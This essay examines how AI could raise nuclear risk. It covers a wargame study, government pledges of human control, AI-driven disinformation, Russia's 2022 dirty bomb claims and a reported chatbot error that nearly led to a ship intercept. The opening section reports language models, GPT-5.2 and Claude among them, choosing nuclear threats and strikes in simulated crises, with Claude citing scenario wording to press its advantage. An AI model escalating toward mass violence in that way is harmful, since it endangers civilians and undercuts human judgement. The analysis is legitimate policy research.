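Critics have objected to the study's "accident" rule. Whenever a model took a nuclear-level action, even a threat, the simulation had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps more severe. At least one accident occurred in 86 percent of games. The rule caused two of the three strategic wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the simulation turned both into all-out war. Yet Payne at one point describes GPT-5.2 as "willing"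 to escalate to that level.

The criticism is fair, though accidents can't explain everything, since the models often chose tactical strikes and strategic threats deliberately. The scoring probably mattered too, because the side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. *AI and Nukes*, by Alan McGowan, quotes a Bulletin article whose author stressed that the researchers had not told the models to escalate or to win at all costs. That may be so, but the simulation cast one side as the aggressor, and some scenarios included the warning that "this opportunity may not come again", which Claude cited in one game as a reason to press its advantage.

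None of this can show what governments will do. The models made the decisions themselves, the arrangement leaders are least likely to accept, and Payne agrees that nobody is proposing it. He also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently. Newer models have since replaced all three that played.

The most useful result for decision-support systems is the apparent effect of deadlines. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so time pressure may not fully explain the difference. Still, a military that tested an advisory system only in exercises without deadlines could misjudge what the system would advise in a crisis.

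### Promises of human control

The wording of governments' promises about AI and nuclear weapons determines which uses they cover. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" plausibly covers recommendations and some filtering. The 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi covered only human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". It isn't binding, and ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* describes it as simpler and "less expansive" than the American policy. It rules out automated launch but barely addresses the use of AI to inform a president about what is happening. According to SIPRI, governments also lack shared definitions of "human control" and "human-in-the-loop".

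In July 2026 Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders met in Rome to discuss the dangers of AI and nuclear weapons. John Mecklin, the Bulletin's editor, moderated a session on AI in nuclear weapon systems on 14 July, and more than a dozen laureates signed a declaration two days later. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026), the Bulletin's report on the assembly, quotes a warning that AI was "rapidly eroding human control over existential decisions". Mecklin therefore took part in the event he reported on. The declaration was not a statement by the Bulletin's Science and Security Board. It shows that the signatories are worried, but it isn't evidence of what militaries have installed.

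Daryl Kimball (2026), who heads the Arms Control Association and was one of Mecklin's panellists, made more specific proposals in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*. He called the human in the loop principle necessary but insufficient. He wanted nuclear powers to report regularly on the AI tools in their nuclear operations, allow independent audits and discuss automatic "firebreaks" against escalation. He also asked them to stop planning for prompt retaliation, which would give leaders more time whatever software they used. Lin's doubts about verification apply to the reports and audits, but much less to a change in a country's own launch plans.

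Kimball also urged Presidents Trump and Xi to use their September 2026 summit in Washington to open high-level talks on nuclear risk and on rules for AI in nuclear weapon systems. Any such rules would have to specify what human control requires, because an officer who approves whatever the warning software reports is still formally in control of the decision.

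## AI and the information that leaders act on in a crisis

AI could also make nuclear war more likely without being part of any nuclear system. In a crisis, a president relies on intelligence reports, news footage, messages from other governments and whatever advisers have read that morning. These are part of the information environment, meaning all the material that leaders and the public use to judge what is happening. AI can add false material to it and increase how much material arrives and how fast.

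### Lin's argument

Herbert Lin's March 2026 article for the Bulletin's magazine, *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*, starts from an older idea, that a dysfunctional information environment can raise nuclear risk. The dysfunction includes falsehoods, provocative messages, distractions and true statements that mislead. Lin argues that large language models make such material far easier to produce. People with little expertise can use them to generate huge amounts of text, and increasingly images and video, so many more people can try to corrupt the information environment.

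In passages republished in the Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* (2026), Lin writes that AI-generated disinformation can be tailored to exploit weaknesses in people and institutions. Analysts who check reports have to take plausible leads seriously, so false ones use up their time. The leaders they brief then think less clearly and have less time to decide. A fabricated report of an unlikely event can get into a crisis briefing and lead to a decision with enormous consequences.

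Large numbers of fabricated leads can do harm even if nobody believes them. In a hypothetical case, analysts have 60 working hours before a briefing and 20 genuine leads to check, or three hours for each. If 100 fabricated leads arrive as well, the analysts have only 30 minutes for each lead, genuine or fabricated, and might miss the detail that shows a frightening but genuine report to be harmless. AI could help them sort the leads, but they would then depend on a filter that also makes mistakes.

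According to the Bulletin's newsletter of 23 March 2026, Lin's three hypothetical scenarios are a crisis over Taiwan, a confrontation between the United States and North Korea, and a NATO exercise that triggers a crisis in Europe. A false report could affect each one differently, as these examples, which are not Lin's, illustrate. In the Taiwan crisis, fake footage of a landing could prompt one side to deploy ships, and the other side would then see a real deployment. A North Korean leader who believed a fabricated American plan to kill him might want to use his weapons before he lost them. A NATO exercise involves real troops and aircraft, so a false report would only have to misstate their purpose.

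In his introduction to the same issue, *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat*, Drollette (2026) describes AI in these scenarios as a "threat multiplier" that could shape perceptions, contaminate intelligence and disrupt the signals that nuclear-armed countries use to show their intentions. He concedes that the scenarios may seem implausible, but says recent history shows otherwise. His example is Russia's "dirty bomb" campaign of October 2022, which Polina Sinovets discusses in an article in the issue.

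### The "dirty bomb" campaign

In October 2022 Russia's defence minister told his NATO counterparts by telephone that Ukraine planned to use a dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives. On 24 October a Russian general, Igor Kirillov, said that two Ukrainian organisations had orders to build the bomb and that the work was in its "final stage", according to AFP's *Russia Claims Ukraine in 'Final Stage' of Creating 'Dirty Bomb'* (2022). The Russian Defence Ministry said it was preparing its forces to operate amid radioactive contamination, as Hennigan (2022) reported for Time. Russia's ambassador to the United Nations then wrote to demand a Security Council meeting. There was never any evidence for the claim, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russia's "dirty bomb" disinformation, annotated* (2022).

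Sinovets argues that the world was close to a second Cuban missile crisis. In her account, Russian forces in Ukraine were near collapse, and President Putin was using the allegation to justify in advance his own possible use of a tactical nuclear weapon. According to Drollette's summary, Putin wanted to intimidate Ukraine and its allies while Russia withdrew 20,000 to 30,000 troops from southern Kherson. *Six Days in October*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also describes a dramatic shift in Russian signalling after two months of battlefield setbacks.

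Very little of what alarmed Western governments seems to have depended on AI. Drollette writes that, according to Sinovets, Putin used deepfakes along with other disinformation. But the main claim spread through telephone calls, a general's statement, state media and a diplomatic letter. The Bulletin's newsletter of 26 March 2026 summarises Sinovets's article without mentioning AI.

Earlier versions of the story were just as low-tech. In February 2022 a Russian newspaper noted that Ukraine had asked NATO for protective clothing and gloves, and concluded that Ukraine must be preparing a man-made disaster. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies catalogued the article in *Russian Misinformation About Ukrainian Radiological Weapons Capabilities and Intentions*. DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022) found that in May, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels made a similar accusation by misrepresenting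 comments from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The campaign also failed to deceive its most important audience. A senior American military official called the allegations false on the day of Kirillov's statement and said the United States monitored the matter daily, according to The Washington Times (2022). The allegations still worried Western leaders, who thought Russia might be preparing a pretext for its own escalation. That worry did not depend on anyone believing the allegations, so more realistic fakes would have added little to it, though they might have persuaded governments that gathered less intelligence of their own.

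So the episode is good evidence that disinformation can be part of a nuclear crisis, but it provides little evidence that AI makes such crises worse. It also counts against Lin's claim that synthetic content often has "more impact than traditional intelligence".

### A false report from inside the US military

We can learn more about AI from a case in spring 2026 that involved no enemy deception. During the war with Iran, an intelligence report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military prepared to intercept the ship, but the report was false, as Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

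*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) reports that an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst used AI to write this answer up as a standard intelligence report, which then circulated in the military. Aircraft were already in the air, and armed personnel were preparing to board, when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

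CNN's account comes from four unnamed people, one of whom said the episode "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, an article for The Intercept, Biddle (2026) suggests that the episode could have led to human extinction. For that to happen, US forces would have had to board the ship, China would have had to retaliate, and the fighting would have had to grow into a nuclear war. Biddle's more convincing point is that the error happened under direct human supervision, while politicians and the technology industry were preoccupied with rogue AI.

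The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. People might have doubted a chatbot's answer on an analyst's screen, but in a familiar format it looked like ordinary intelligence. It is encouraging that people caught the mistake, but they did so only after the aircraft had taken off. According to CNN, the American military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

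### Psychic numbing

The psychologist Paul Slovic and Lin cite the CNN report in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, an essay the Bulletin published on 2 October 2026. They argue that people could remain nominally in charge throughout such a disaster. The AI could cause it just by worsening existing weaknesses in human judgement, without launching a weapon, recommending a strike or intending any harm.

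One of those weaknesses is psychic numbing, the failure of concern to grow in proportion to the number of people harmed. A leader may understand that two million deaths are 20 times as many as 100,000 but not feel anywhere near 20 times as concerned. Attention is also limited, so saving troops or ending a war can dominate a leader's thinking while the famine and collapse of health care that might follow a nuclear war seem vague and remote.

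Slovic and Lin's evidence comes from *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026), a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a hypothetical ground war with Iran that the United States could win. A nuclear strike on a major Iranian city would end the war sooner, with no further deaths among American troops. Some participants read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and others that it would kill 2 million. Support for the strike was only four percentage points lower in the second group, at 27.6 percent compared with 31.6 percent.

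The researchers later showed participants both strikes side by side and asked them to reconsider. Support for the larger strike fell to 5.1 percent. But total support for using either strike rose to 40 percent, and most of it was for the strike that would kill 100,000 people.

The fall to 5.1 percent is not surprising, since anyone who wanted a nuclear strike to end the war would obviously prefer the one that killed fewer people. The rise to 40 percent is harder to explain. When the smaller strike was the only nuclear option, 31.6 percent chose it. The share willing to use a nuclear weapon rose by about eight percentage points when a deadlier option was added, although the smaller strike was just as deadly as before. Slovic and Lin call this a "better nuclear bomb" mindset. They worry that a Pentagon review meant to give the president more nuclear options could lower the threshold for using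 any of them.

Numbing may not explain all of the first result. Some people oppose every nuclear strike on principle, and others may support any strike that protects American troops, so the death toll would make little difference to either group. However, Slovic and colleagues found that even opponents of nuclear weapons became more accepting of their use as projected American troop deaths rose. The public's survey answers also may not predict what a president with military advisers would decide. In a chapter on behavioural approaches to nuclear strategy, Harrington and Downer conclude that cognitive psychology is much less useful to the field than many of its advocates suppose.

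The experiment did not involve AI. Participants received clear casualty figures, and nobody tried to deceive or rush them. The experiment therefore supports Slovic and Lin's premise about human judgement, but not their premise that AI makes it worse. It also shows why more accurate information might not be enough, because people can know the right number and still give it too little weight.

Researchers at Wharton found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results, and rely on the AI's judgement even when they know it is wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender" (Defense One, 2026). A Princeton paper found that chatbots which flatter their users' views give them false confidence. Neither finding concerns leaders in a nuclear crisis, but an analyst who trusts a chatbot's account of a ship's cargo may be making the same mistake.

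### Launchers that really are moving

Slovic and Lin imagine a military exercise to show how AI could cause trouble without making an error. AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving. The official who receives this information is uncertain and worried, and interprets the movement as possible preparation for an attack, but may have misunderstood its purpose.

Suppose the official's government then puts its own forces on alert. The other side's AI detects the alert, also correctly, and officials there take it as a sign that an attack is coming. Both governments now have accurate reports of increasingly alarming behaviour, most of which is a reaction to their own. Faster detection would give officials less time between reactions to ask what the first movement meant.

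Ordinary satellites and human analysts could start the same spiral, so the example doesn't show that the spiral requires AI. AI might even prevent it by showing that the launchers followed the same route in last year's exercise. Whether AI raises the risk here depends on whether it supplies context as quickly as alarming facts, and whether anyone has time to read that context.

### Classified sources and old tricks

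Besides what circulates online, leaders have satellites, intercepted communications and intelligence agencies, which presumably helped American officials dismiss the dirty bomb story so quickly. This is a strong objection to the idea that a viral deepfake could start a nuclear war by itself, at least where a government has good intelligence and a few hours to use it.

This objection is weaker when AI also processes the classified material. The chatbot that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo had drawn on signals intelligence, and its error reached other officials in a classified system they had reason to trust. Shanahan warns that AI in and around nuclear command could create "false confidence" in the information that shapes leaders' understanding of events. Leaders who receive secret briefings also still see public content on their phones. President Trump, for example, shared the AI-generated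 "medbed" videos that the board cited in its 2026 statement.

Deception is much older than AI, as Drollette acknowledges by starting his introduction with the Trojan horse. He argues that the realism and volume of today's fakes are new. Lin adds that they can be tailored to an audience and that more people can make them. Some of the Russian material in the James Martin Center's catalogue included photos with grammatical errors that native Ukrainian speakers would be unlikely to make, but a language model could have corrected them in seconds.

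How much each of these replies matters depends on the crisis. Volume would have added little in October 2022, when a minister needed only to make one claim by telephone. It matters more when analysts already have too much to read. Speed matters when leaders must decide before checks are finished. A fake that takes two days to expose may be harmless in a crisis that lasts a month, but not in one that lasts an afternoon. The danger is probably greatest for a government with few satellites of its own and a nuclear-armed neighbour. Even Peter W. Singer, the sceptic who wrote the AI Frontiers essay, worries about misperception too.

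### The comparison with nuclear winter

AI may also change the information environment so gradually that no single crisis would reveal it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat*, which is also an essay and not a board statement, compares AI to nuclear winter rather than nuclear war. Nuclear winter is the global cooling and crop failure that could follow a nuclear war if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight. The essay responded to a one-sentence statement from May 2023 in which leading AI figures ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

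On this view, comparing AI to a sudden nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. The essay treats AI as a disruption that spreads through global systems in complex and uncertain ways. Disinformation creates distrust, social media algorithms increase polarisation, and synthetic media weaken people's shared sense of reality.

This resembles the slow effect that the board described in 2020, in which propaganda wears down a society's ability to deal with danger. The analogy is helpful because it directs attention to damage that builds up between crises, but it doesn't establish that the damage makes nuclear war more likely. That would require a further link, such as distrust leading voters to reject an arms-control treaty or leaders to stop believing one another's denials. It would also be hard to separate AI's contribution from that of the politicians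 and broadcasters who were already spreading distrust.

### What could reduce the danger

Slovic and Lin want institutional guardrails to protect leaders "from their worst impulses, even when AI pressures them to act". The right guardrail depends on what has gone wrong. If the military had required someone to check the original intelligence before acting on an AI-generated report, that check might have stopped the operation against the Chinese ship before any aircraft took off. The same check would not restrain leaders reacting to launchers that really are moving, because it would confirm the report.

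In that case officials need to know what the other side intends, and may have to ask. Even the dirty bomb allegation led to some contact of this kind. On 24 October 2022, the day of Kirillov's statement, the heads of the American and Russian armed forces spoke for the first time since May.
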